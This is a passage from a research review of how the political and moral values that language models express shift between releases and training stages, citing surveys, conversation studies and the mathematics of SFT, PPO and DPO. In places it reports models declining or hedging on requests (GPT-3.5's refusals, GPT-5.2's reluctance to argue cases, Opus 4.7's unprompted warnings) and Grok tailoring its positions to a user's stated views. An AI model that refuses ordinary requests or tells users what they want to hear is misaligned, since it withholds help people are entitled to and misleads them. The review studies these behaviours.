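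### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models have the longest record. Tao and colleagues tested five of them, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the ten map questions. All five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The releases differed on the traditional–secular axis, where DeepSeek's models also reportedly diverge.

The questions may partly explain the gap. Two of the five on that axis, about God and national pride, assume a human respondent, and a cautious model may try to avoid a third, about abortion. Small changes in how a release handles roles and sensitive subjects would affect the answers to these three questions first. To test this conjecture, one could leave out each question in turn and see whether the gap remains.

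Averaging over several prompt wordings somewhat reduces the risk of accidental results, but it helps less in comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, because GPT-3 was tested with only one wording. The wordings differ only in how they describe the respondent, so comparing them can't show whether a model generally tends to agree or to choose the first option.

Another study, *“Turning right”?* (2025), ran the Political Compass test more than 3,000 times on several versions of ChatGPT. This online test uses responses to 62 statements to place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. All versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, but the newer ones were significantly further to the right. With so many tests, random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the difference. However, a change in how readily ChatGPT agrees with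 statements, regardless of their content, could still explain it.

The shift is also easy to overstate. The test scores the strength of an opinion as well as its direction, so a newer version of a left-leaning model will look less left-wing if it expresses the same views more mildly. Choosing "agree" where the older version chose "strongly agree" can move it right on the chart, towards the centre.

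Answers to moral dilemmas have changed in a less orderly way between releases. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) describes an experiment by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, who put the trolley problem and similar cases to three OpenAI models as if asking for legal advice, and told the models which principle to follow. GPT-3.5 responded to these instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", meaning that it chose whatever produced the best overall result, and it practically ignored an instruction to follow moral rules instead. The later o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance rules against results when asked to.

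These changes are hard to describe as movement along a scale. GPT-3.5's refusals leave its position partly unknown, so GPT-4's apparent turn to utilitarianism may partly reflect fewer refusals. o3-mini differs from GPT-4 mainly in how much instructions can change its answers. A survey that never varies the instructions would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal to a court or company that wants advice based on its own principles. o3-mini is also a small reasoning model, not GPT-4's direct successor, so the two differ in size and reasoning as well as generation.

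*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) covers many more versions. Its 52 models include snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 to April 2024, two versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups, which differ in features such as their members' age, number and species. Researchers use a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives each feature, then calculate the overall distance between its weights and those of the people who took the test online. Updates did not consistently bring the models closer to people's weights. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer.

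A distance from people is an awkward measure of a shift between releases, however. If the old version lies at distance d₁ from the human result and the new one at distance d₂, the distance between the two versions can be anything in the range

$$|d_1 - d_2| \;\le\; \text{shift} \;\le\; d_1 + d_2$$

Two versions whose answers are each 0.5 away from people's answers may be identical, or they may be as much as 1.0 apart. If one release puts more weight on saving the young than people do, and the next puts less weight on it by the same amount, the distance from people stays the same while the advice reverses. An unchanged distance is therefore weak evidence that the values haven't changed, and a study of updates should also compare the versions with each other.

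### Moral judgements across six developers

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) studied releases from several companies using moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. The theory holds that people's moral reactions draw on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives weight all six more equally. Kirgis used 116 short scenes that researchers had already shown to a nationally representative sample of Americans. Each scene describes a violation of one foundation or of only a social norm. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4.

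The 21 models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. For most of them, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers to each question. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he could instead read off the probabilities of the three likeliest ratings and combine them:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k \, p_k$$

where s is a rating and p is its probability. This removes sampling noise almost completely, but it effectively counts any probability outside the top three as a rating of zero, which can make scores slightly too low. It also means that OpenAI's o3-mini and the other OpenAI models had different scoring methods, an unnecessary complication in a comparison within one line.

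On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty violations, on which OpenAI's models were particularly lenient. The theory fitted the models fairly well. As it predicts, models that rated loyalty violations severely also tended to rate violations of authority and sanctity severely, but ratings for care and fairness were not related in the way it predicts. The words that models used to justify their ratings differed between developers in much the same way as the ratings did.

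Kirgis then reduced the ratings to two dimensions and plotted the models beside the human average. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, toward more care, fairness and liberty and less loyalty and authority. Smaller and earlier models were closer to it, as were models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

Kirgis gives no figure for any single step from one release to the next, and the confidence intervals are for each developer's average. Repeating a query also doesn't measure how answers change with its wording. The result is therefore better evidence of a general tendency than of any particular shift. Capability also isn't the same as release date. The set includes Claude 3 Opus alongside the later but smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters alongside the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. A trend from smaller to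 larger models could appear even if successive models of the same size hardly changed.

V3 and R1, the two DeepSeek models that share a base, were both among those clustered near the human average. In this survey, two quite different kinds of post-training therefore seem to have produced roughly similar results. A plot of 21 models is too coarse to rule out a moderate difference between them, but it is some evidence against the idea that post-training alone can easily move a DeepSeek model to the other end of a scale.

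Kirgis notes that the study can't determine whether the differences arise in pretraining or post-training. The clustering by developer is consistent with an effect of fine-tuning and human feedback, but each developer also has its own pretraining data. Kirgis also suggests that many of the loyalty scenes set loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, a model could come to judge disloyalty more mildly without anyone trying to change its views on loyalty.

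Other work on moral judgements has had mixed results. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) also used short moral scenes, on six platforms. It found mostly stable profiles within and across models, with a few exceptions. *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (Naser, 2026) followed changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan lists it among the studies of deployed models that don't state how small a change they could detect.

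### Forced choices

A model can stay near the middle of a rating scale, but not when it must choose between two options. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) has a model choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, over thousands of pairs, and combines the choices into a ranking. It presents the rankings as showing what each model favours, trusts and wants to see gain influence. Like survey answers, the rankings measure expressed values.

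The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is to give every option a score u and assume that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores. In the common Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so scores from two releases are comparable only if both releases chose among the same options.

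The scores are much more useful than the ranks for measuring a shift. In an invented example, an old release chooses country A over country B 55% of the time and the new one 45%. The two countries swap places in the ranking, although the share has moved by only 10 points and the difference in scores has gone from 0.2 to −0.2. If the share instead falls from 95% to 70%, the difference in scores drops from 2.9 to 0.8, a much larger change, yet the ranking stays the same.

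The dashboard covers two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and one model each from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The two Anthropic models have different family names, so a difference between them may reflect the type of model as much as its generation. The dashboard has no earlier releases from the other companies to compare. It therefore doesn't measure shifts between releases, but it could serve as a baseline. Researchers could give the same pairs to every new release, though they would also need to present each pair in both orders.

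### Is there a common direction?

Most of the models fall in the same broad region of cultural values. OpenAI's five releases resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries, most of The Economist's 25 models were secular and self-expressive, and all twenty in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. This doesn't imply that successive releases moved in the same direction, because each could land somewhere in that region without being further into it than the last.

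The trend Kirgis found is the best evidence for a common direction, but it isn't strong. If each of the six developers' models were equally likely to move towards the human average or away from it, at least five of the six would move away about 11% of the time. The six also aren't independent, because the companies train on much of the same web text and learn from each other's methods.

The Moral Machine results also show that more capable models don't always answer less like people, since larger open models came closer to human choices. This is compatible with Kirgis's finding because Kirgis compared models with Americans on everyday misconduct, while the Moral Machine study compared them with an international online audience on fatal accidents. Neither finding is evidence that a developer's models are becoming more or less like people in general.

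ChatGPT's move to the right on the Political Compass can also be reconciled with Kirgis's finding that more capable models, including OpenAI's, gave more weight to concerns that liberals stress, although these two results seem to conflict more directly. The left–right axis of the Political Compass measures economic views, which none of the moral foundations covers, so a release can become more moderate on taxes and trade while judging disloyalty more leniently. The Economist found a similar split in Grok, which was more centrist than other models on economic questions but just as liberal on social ones.

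Fan and colleagues found large changes between generations of open models, with no consistent direction. The changes exceeded what chance would produce, even when the team left out any one benchmark or any one line of models. These benchmarks don't measure opinions, but the results show that a new generation doesn't have to change in the same direction as the previous one.

An overall average can also stay nearly the same while answers on one subject change consistently. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a model on seven kinds of behaviour after fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the share on self-interest fell by about 18. Something similar could happen between ordinary releases. Loyalty is the most likely subject, since it had the widest gap between models and people in Kirgis's survey and explained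 most of the main difference among the models. The Inglehart–Welzel map has no question about loyalty to friends, colleagues or employers, so support for loyalty could decline steadily over many releases without changing a model's position on the map.

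## Do the shifts also appear in open-ended answers and real conversations?

Differences between releases also appear outside questionnaires. Most are small on average, but how a model treats particular users can still change a lot.

### Three Claude models in real conversations

Anthropic's July 2026 study compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 309,815 conversations on Claude.ai. Sonnet and Opus are separate lines, so only Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are successive releases. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, and all required Claude to weigh trade-offs or make a subjective judgement. Anthropic used about 5,000 conversations per model in each of the 20 languages most used on the site.

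Anthropic looked for broad patterns in its 339 value labels by finding labels that tend to occur together. For example, answers labelled "warmth" are often also labelled "encouragement", and less often "accuracy". This pattern gives an axis from warmth to rigour, and a conversation's position on it depends on which group of labels dominates. Anthropic found three more axes the same way. One runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution (guarding against risk and harm). Another runs from depth (explaining fully) to brevity (doing only what the user asked), and the last from candour (admitting uncertainty) to execution (delivering a polished, confident result).

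Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, then averaged each model's conversations. The positions below are those averages, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | deference 0.14 | deference 0.09 | caution 0.24 |
| Warmth–rigour | warmth 0.17 | rigour 0.10 | rigour, about 0.07 (calculated) |
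| Depth–brevity | brevity 0.14 | brevity 0.08 | depth 0.23 |

The calculated figure assumes that the three positions on an axis average to about zero, as they should with equal samples. The figure fits poorly with Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigour, but the two Opus releases are probably close on this axis. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.6 leans towards execution and Opus 4.7 towards candour.

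The largest shift between the Opus releases is on the axis from deference to caution, where they are 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 standard deviations apart. Suppose that each model's conversations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation near one. If someone draws one conversation at random from each release, the probability that the Opus 4.7 conversation is the more cautious is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.233) \approx 0.59$$

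where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With identical releases, the probability would be 0.50. A single conversation would therefore reveal very little about which release a person was using. Across all three models, the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation along this axis.

The same shift makes a bigger difference at the extremes. Under the same assumption, about 3.9% of Opus 4.7's conversations would lie more than two standard deviations towards caution, roughly twice the 1.8% for Opus 4.6. This may be why Claude.ai users commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models.

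Sampling noise can't explain a gap this large. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.004 if the conversations are independent.

On two of the three axes, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is also larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The two Opus releases differ by 0.33 on deference and caution and 0.31 on depth and brevity, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 0.05 and 0.06. On warmth and rigour, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.27 apart, which is more than the difference between the two Opus releases.

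In practice, Opus 4.7 warns about risks without being asked, challenges false assumptions and criticises the user's work more often than Opus 4.6, which gets straight to the point and keeps to what the user asked for.

The Decoder reports that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. Each axis depends mainly on a small set of labels, so two releases could differ on a rarer value and still score the same on every axis. The two ends of an axis are also not always true opposites, because the same conversation can show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

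Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, assigned all the labels. Using the same model throughout removes most of the effect of its general bias on the comparison, but not the effect of any tendency to favour its own style. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. It also points out that the results match what users and its own staff had noticed about the models. The Decoder objects that this match is not an independent check, because Anthropic had itself described the models that way.

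Two features of the sample make the 0.33 harder to interpret. Users chose their own models, and people who pick the newest Opus may write differently in ways the controls don't capture. Only a twentieth of the sample is in English. Claude's values vary with language, most of all on the axis between warmth and rigour, so the shift in English conversations could be larger or smaller than the average.

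An earlier version change seems to have made less difference. About 91% of the conversations that Huang and colleagues collected in February 2025 came from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they analysed Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately, the results were very similar. But they compared broad patterns among thousands of labels, so they might have missed a shift of a third of a standard deviation.

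### Political answers from week to week

*Changing Tunes*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 topics and were based on real regulatory changes. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted measurably along the left–right spectrum, increasingly to the right. The shifts were small overall but larger for some topics and models, and they often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more and expressed less certainty over time.

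The hedging could account for part of the rightward drift, just as milder answers could on the Political Compass. The choice of questions may also matter, because a model with more recent training data may know about a regulation that its predecessor didn't.

The chatbots' ratings of presidential actions in Vasilyev's study also changed little on average, but some changed more. After 25 days, a quarter of the ratings had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points, even for the chatbots whose systems had not visibly changed.

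The link between shifts and releases has a precedent in the 2024 US election season. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models from July to November, most of them daily. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it lay from the average embedding of that model's answers to the same question:

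$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert}$$

Here u is the embedding of one day's answer and ū is the average over all days. A lasting jump in d is evidence that the answers changed on a particular date. GPT-4o's d jumped on 2 October, when OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version. No other model's d jumped on that date, so the update is very probably the cause.

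Other jumps are harder to explain. On 3 September, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed at once, although Cen and colleagues knew of no update that would explain it. They were calling fixed versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so the cause may lie in the study's own software. The team began calling a differently named Perplexity model that day and may have changed something else at the same time. Another unexplained jump followed on 24 September.

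A clear jump may not reflect a change in values. When asked about the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said before 3 September that an accurate prediction wasn't possible. Afterwards, it apologised and said it couldn't predict the result. The embedding changed because the wording did, but the position stayed the same. Cen and colleagues also found irregular day-to-day variation with random sampling switched off and no internet access, so a jump counts as evidence of an update only if it persists.

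### Whom Grok answers

A much larger change occurred between two xAI releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted conversations in which a user reveals a view on abortion, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. A judge model classifies each answer by whether it takes a position and, if it does, scores it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that sets out both sides without endorsing either counts as a refusal. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each of five types of user, with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July.

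Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers until the user pressed it a second time. It then took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones, far more often than with conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions sooner, and took them with conservatives more often than Grok 3 did. It took a position with 34% of strongly liberal users at the first question, and by the second time users pressed it, it did so with 62% of moderate conservatives and 32% of strong conservatives.

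The two versions also differed in the positions they took. When Grok 3 took a position, it moved towards the user's side for both liberals and conservatives, with an average score of 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Its answers averaged 0.83 for strong conservatives and 3.58 for moderate ones, while its answers to liberals scored 4.7 at the first question and 3.9 by the last. When Grok 3 gave a strongly liberal user an answer, it usually expressed firm support for legal abortion, whereas Grok 4.3 would have given the same user an answer close to the middle.

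If refusals count as a neutral 5, almost none of this is visible. The two releases then average 5.10 and 4.72. The average is

$$\bar{s} = 5 + a\,(m - 5)$$

where a is the share of answers that take a position and m is their mean score. In Timoneda's main study, Grok 4.3 took a position in only 15% of its answers on abortion. At that rate, the average would fall only to 4.25 even if every one of those answers called for a complete ban.

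Some of the detailed figures are weak because they rest on few conversations that produced a position. Grok 3 gave strong conservatives only two positions, both scored at 0. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for this comparison, whereas the main study used two. The two releases also answered different shares of each group's conversations, so some of the change in average scores may come from which conversations produced an answer. The overall pattern is still too large to dismiss, particularly the drop in scores from above 9 to below 5 for liberal users.

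The comparison also doesn't show when the behaviour changed, because xAI released Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.2 between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Nobody can now repeat the Grok 3 half, because that model is no longer available to query. Timoneda could make the comparison only because the February conversations had been saved.

### Equal treatment of left and right

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested many releases on the same 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They asked each model to describe both subjects in a pair as good and as bad, using five wordings, such as "Argue that..." and "Tell me how...".

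A judge model then produced two scores. For sentiment consistency, it checked the two answers in a pair for unequal treatment, such as caveats in only one answer. For helpfulness consistency, it rated how directly each answer did what the user asked, and Phan and colleagues averaged the ratings. The overall score is the mean of the two scores.

| Release | Average | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
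|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 62.5% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 3 | 54.4% | 78.5% | 30.4% |
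| Grok 4 | 50.5% | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 87.6% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 60.1% | 82.7% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

These scores are meant to measure whether a model treats both sides equally, and they don't show which side it favours. If one release were harsher on capitalism and the next equally harsh on socialism, both could get the same score. The judge notes the direction of any bias, but the score doesn't include it. Treating both sides equally is also different from holding moderate views. In a separate test of policy preferences, Claude Opus 4.7 and a small Qwen model that Phan and colleagues trained for consistency had the same position on a left–right axis, but Opus 4.7's average consistency score was 51.8% and the Qwen model's was 78.3%.

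OpenAI's scores moved the most. The average fell by almost 22 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, then rose by 14 points to GPT-5.5. About 18 of the 22 points came from lower helpfulness. The helpfulness score rises with willingness to help either side, so a model that half-helps everyone can score the same as one that fully helps the left and refuses the right. The drop is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5.2 was more reluctant than GPT-5 to argue a political case on request, and only weak evidence that it was more partisan.

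Phan and colleagues don't give error margins for this series, but a rough limit is easy to calculate. The 50 pairs, two directions and five wordings make 500 pairs of answers. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the difference between two releases has a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points, if the pairs of answers are independent. If all the answers on one subject moved together, the 500 would shrink to 50 and the limit would rise to 10 points. OpenAI's drop of 22 points exceeds twice even the larger figure. The rise of 3.5 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could easily be noise.

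Wording has a large effect in this test too. Opus 4.7's helpfulness score was 89.6% when the prompt said "Argue that..." but 38.9% when it said "Tell me how...". A new release could score much higher by treating the second wording more like the first.

GPT-5.5 judged the whole series, including itself. Phan and colleagues also had three other models judge some current releases. Among GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, GPT-5.5 scored highest when it was the judge and lowest under each of the other judges. The advantage was only two or three points, so it explains little of OpenAI's recovery after GPT-5.2, but it could change the order of closely matched releases.

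Comparing only the first and last releases in a line can hide larger shifts between them. Grok 4.3 scored 6 points below Grok 3, but in between, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 13 points above Grok 3. Grok 4.3 then fell 12 points below Grok 4.2. Part of the earlier rise may be because Grok 4.1 Fast is a different variant.

### Do surveys and conversations agree?

The political shift in OpenAI's models goes in roughly the same direction in open-ended answers and real conversations. On the Political Compass, newer versions of ChatGPT were further right than older ones, but still on the left of the chart. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) reports a similar change across 4,000 answers from GPT versions. The newer versions appeared less left-leaning but still showed progressive personality profiles. *Changing Tunes* also reports a rightward drift, although it combines models from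 three companies.

For Claude, the two methods measure such different things that their results can hardly be compared. For example, asking about the importance of God can't reveal that Opus 4.7 gives more unprompted warnings. Even two measures of open-ended answers can shift differently. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, Claude became noticeably more cautious in real conversations, but its willingness to argue political cases in Phan and colleagues' test barely changed (62.5% and 64.3%).

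Surveys also normally include no information about the user, which can completely hide a shift. When Timoneda asked about abortion without giving the user an identity, five of the six current systems refused at least 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 always refused under this condition, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to users identified as strong conservatives. If its successor stopped taking positions with these users, or started taking them with liberals too, a survey that didn't identify the user would record the same refusals as before.

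A model may also express some of its position before anyone asks for it. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused about three-quarters of Timoneda's direct questions on abortion, but it had already responded to several statements of the user's views. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.92 on the abortion scale for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Mistral's model did much the same. A survey consists only of the direct question, so it would miss any change in these earlier replies.

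The system prompt in a developer's app can widen the gap further, since researchers usually survey the model without it. Anthropic's prompt asks Claude to be even-handed. When Phan and colleagues added it to Opus 4.7, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average stayed at about 52%. A developer could therefore change how a model's politics come across to users between two releases by changing the prompt, and researchers who survey the model without the prompt would miss the change.

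A direct comparison would need to cover the same topics in both formats. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet, both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice. Giving both sets of prompts to two successive releases would show whether a shift in survey answers on, say, divorce or obedience also appears in the advice the model gives about a marriage or a child.

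## Does supervised fine-tuning set the values, and does preference training change them?

Early studies of chatbots' political opinions pointed to human feedback as the source of those opinions. Later experiments tested the same model at several points in its training and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had the larger effect, while preference training often changed little. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the early studies couldn't separate the effects of the two stages.

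### The early case for human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls and recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer. This produces a spread of answers, like a poll result. They then scored the match between a model and a group of people as

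$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here Q is the set of questions, N is the number of answer options, and D₁ and D₂ are the two answer distributions. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

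OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals and conservatives almost equally, scoring 0.774 and 0.773. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, matched liberals (0.721) better than conservatives (0.683). Both scores were lower than davinci's, mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, while people within any group disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

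Researchers had reason to suspect that human feedback changes the values a model expresses. Santurkar and colleagues recount that in 2022, Perez and colleagues asked models contentious questions written by other language models, and found that those trained on human feedback often gave left-leaning answers. OpenAI's tuned models also best matched the opinions of people who resembled the workers OpenAI had hired to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated.

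But the "human feedback" group in this study includes both models tuned with supervised learning and models tuned with reinforcement learning, and the companies had published only incomplete descriptions of these models. AI21's tuned model also behaved much like the base models. The study is good evidence that OpenAI's post-training changed the opinions its models expressed, but it doesn't show which stage did so.

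In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models scored close to the centre, but their scores were also hard to distinguish from random answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that post-training introduced the lean. The base models failed to give a valid answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models. When Rozado checked the automatic labelling by hand, he agreed with it on 93% of the chat models' answers but only 56% of the base models'.

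A model that answers at random will score near the political centre whatever its training text favours. Rozado therefore considers the base results inconclusive, and says pretraining may still create a lean that appears only once a model can answer questions. He also fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets of left-leaning text and another on about 32,000 right-leaning ones, and each moved in the intended direction. SFT can therefore change a model's politics with fairly little data, but this doesn't show that it did so in the commercial models.

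### One base model, two sets of examples

Bhatia and colleagues could separate the stages because they did the training themselves. Their measure of a model's value on topic T is the probability of each stance, averaged over questions x and answers y:

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big]_{s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

They measure change in two ways. Drift magnitude is the difference in one of the three probabilities between two points in training, t and t′:

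$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

If the probability of expressing support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the change was nearly complete after a tenth of training.

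The four base models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned them on one of two public datasets. WildChat provided about 256,000 examples from conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca provided about 47,000 instructions and answers that text-davinci-003 generated from 175 examples written by people.

The same base model expressed different opinions depending on which of the two datasets it was trained on. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but increased the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat shift took 9% of the training, but it may have been faster, because the team saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps out of roughly 6,000, and the 9% mark corresponds to the first copy.

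The datasets have the same slants as the models trained on them. On the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions and were not meant to promote particular opinions.

In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% declined to take a position and 38% gave a balanced discussion. The 0.38 shift therefore probably reflects, in large part, GPT-3.5's tendency to decline such questions.

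The starting point of 0.38 is also uncertain, because base models are bad at answering questions. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which measures how alike different models' answers are, notes that part of the step from base model to SFT is "learning to answer at all". Comparing the two fine-tuned versions avoids this problem. Both can answer questions and come from the same base, so the large difference between them must come from the fine-tuning. This comparison is the study's best evidence that SFT data can set a model's expressed values.

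### How PPO and DPO tie a model to its starting point

Preference training normally begins with the SFT model and discourages large departures from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of RLHF, which developers usually pursue with PPO, as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

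The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to the model's answers. In the second, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI applied such a penalty at every token when training InstructGPT, an early assistant, to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

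The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a made-up example, an SFT model opposes immigration in 5% of its answers, and those answers score one point higher than the rest. With β at 0.5, the odds of an opposing answer are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the share of opposing answers rises to 28%. With β at 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the share rises to 74%. If scores are distributed the same way among opposing answers as among the rest, the share stays at 5% whatever the value of β.

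DPO aims for the same solution but needs no reward model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. Each g compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the SFT model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where SFT left them.

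### Why ordinary preference data changes little

Bhatia and colleagues further trained their SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and requires a fixed margin between the two answers' length-adjusted probabilities.

The paper describes the changes from preference training as minimal. With UltraFeedback, PPO increased support by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate action. DPO increased it by at most 0.07. SimPO had the largest effect, increasing support on climate action by 0.27, which is not so small compared with the 0.38 increase from SFT.

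Some of these changes could be noise. If the fifty questions on each topic are a sample of what people might ask about it, the standard error of a change is at most √2 × 0.5/√50, or 0.10. But the probability of a neutral answer fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, by 0.05 to 0.24. Perhaps real answers scored higher than refusals in UltraFeedback, whose ratings depend partly on helpfulness. If so, ordinary preference training can make a model more opinionated even though nobody has chosen the opinions.

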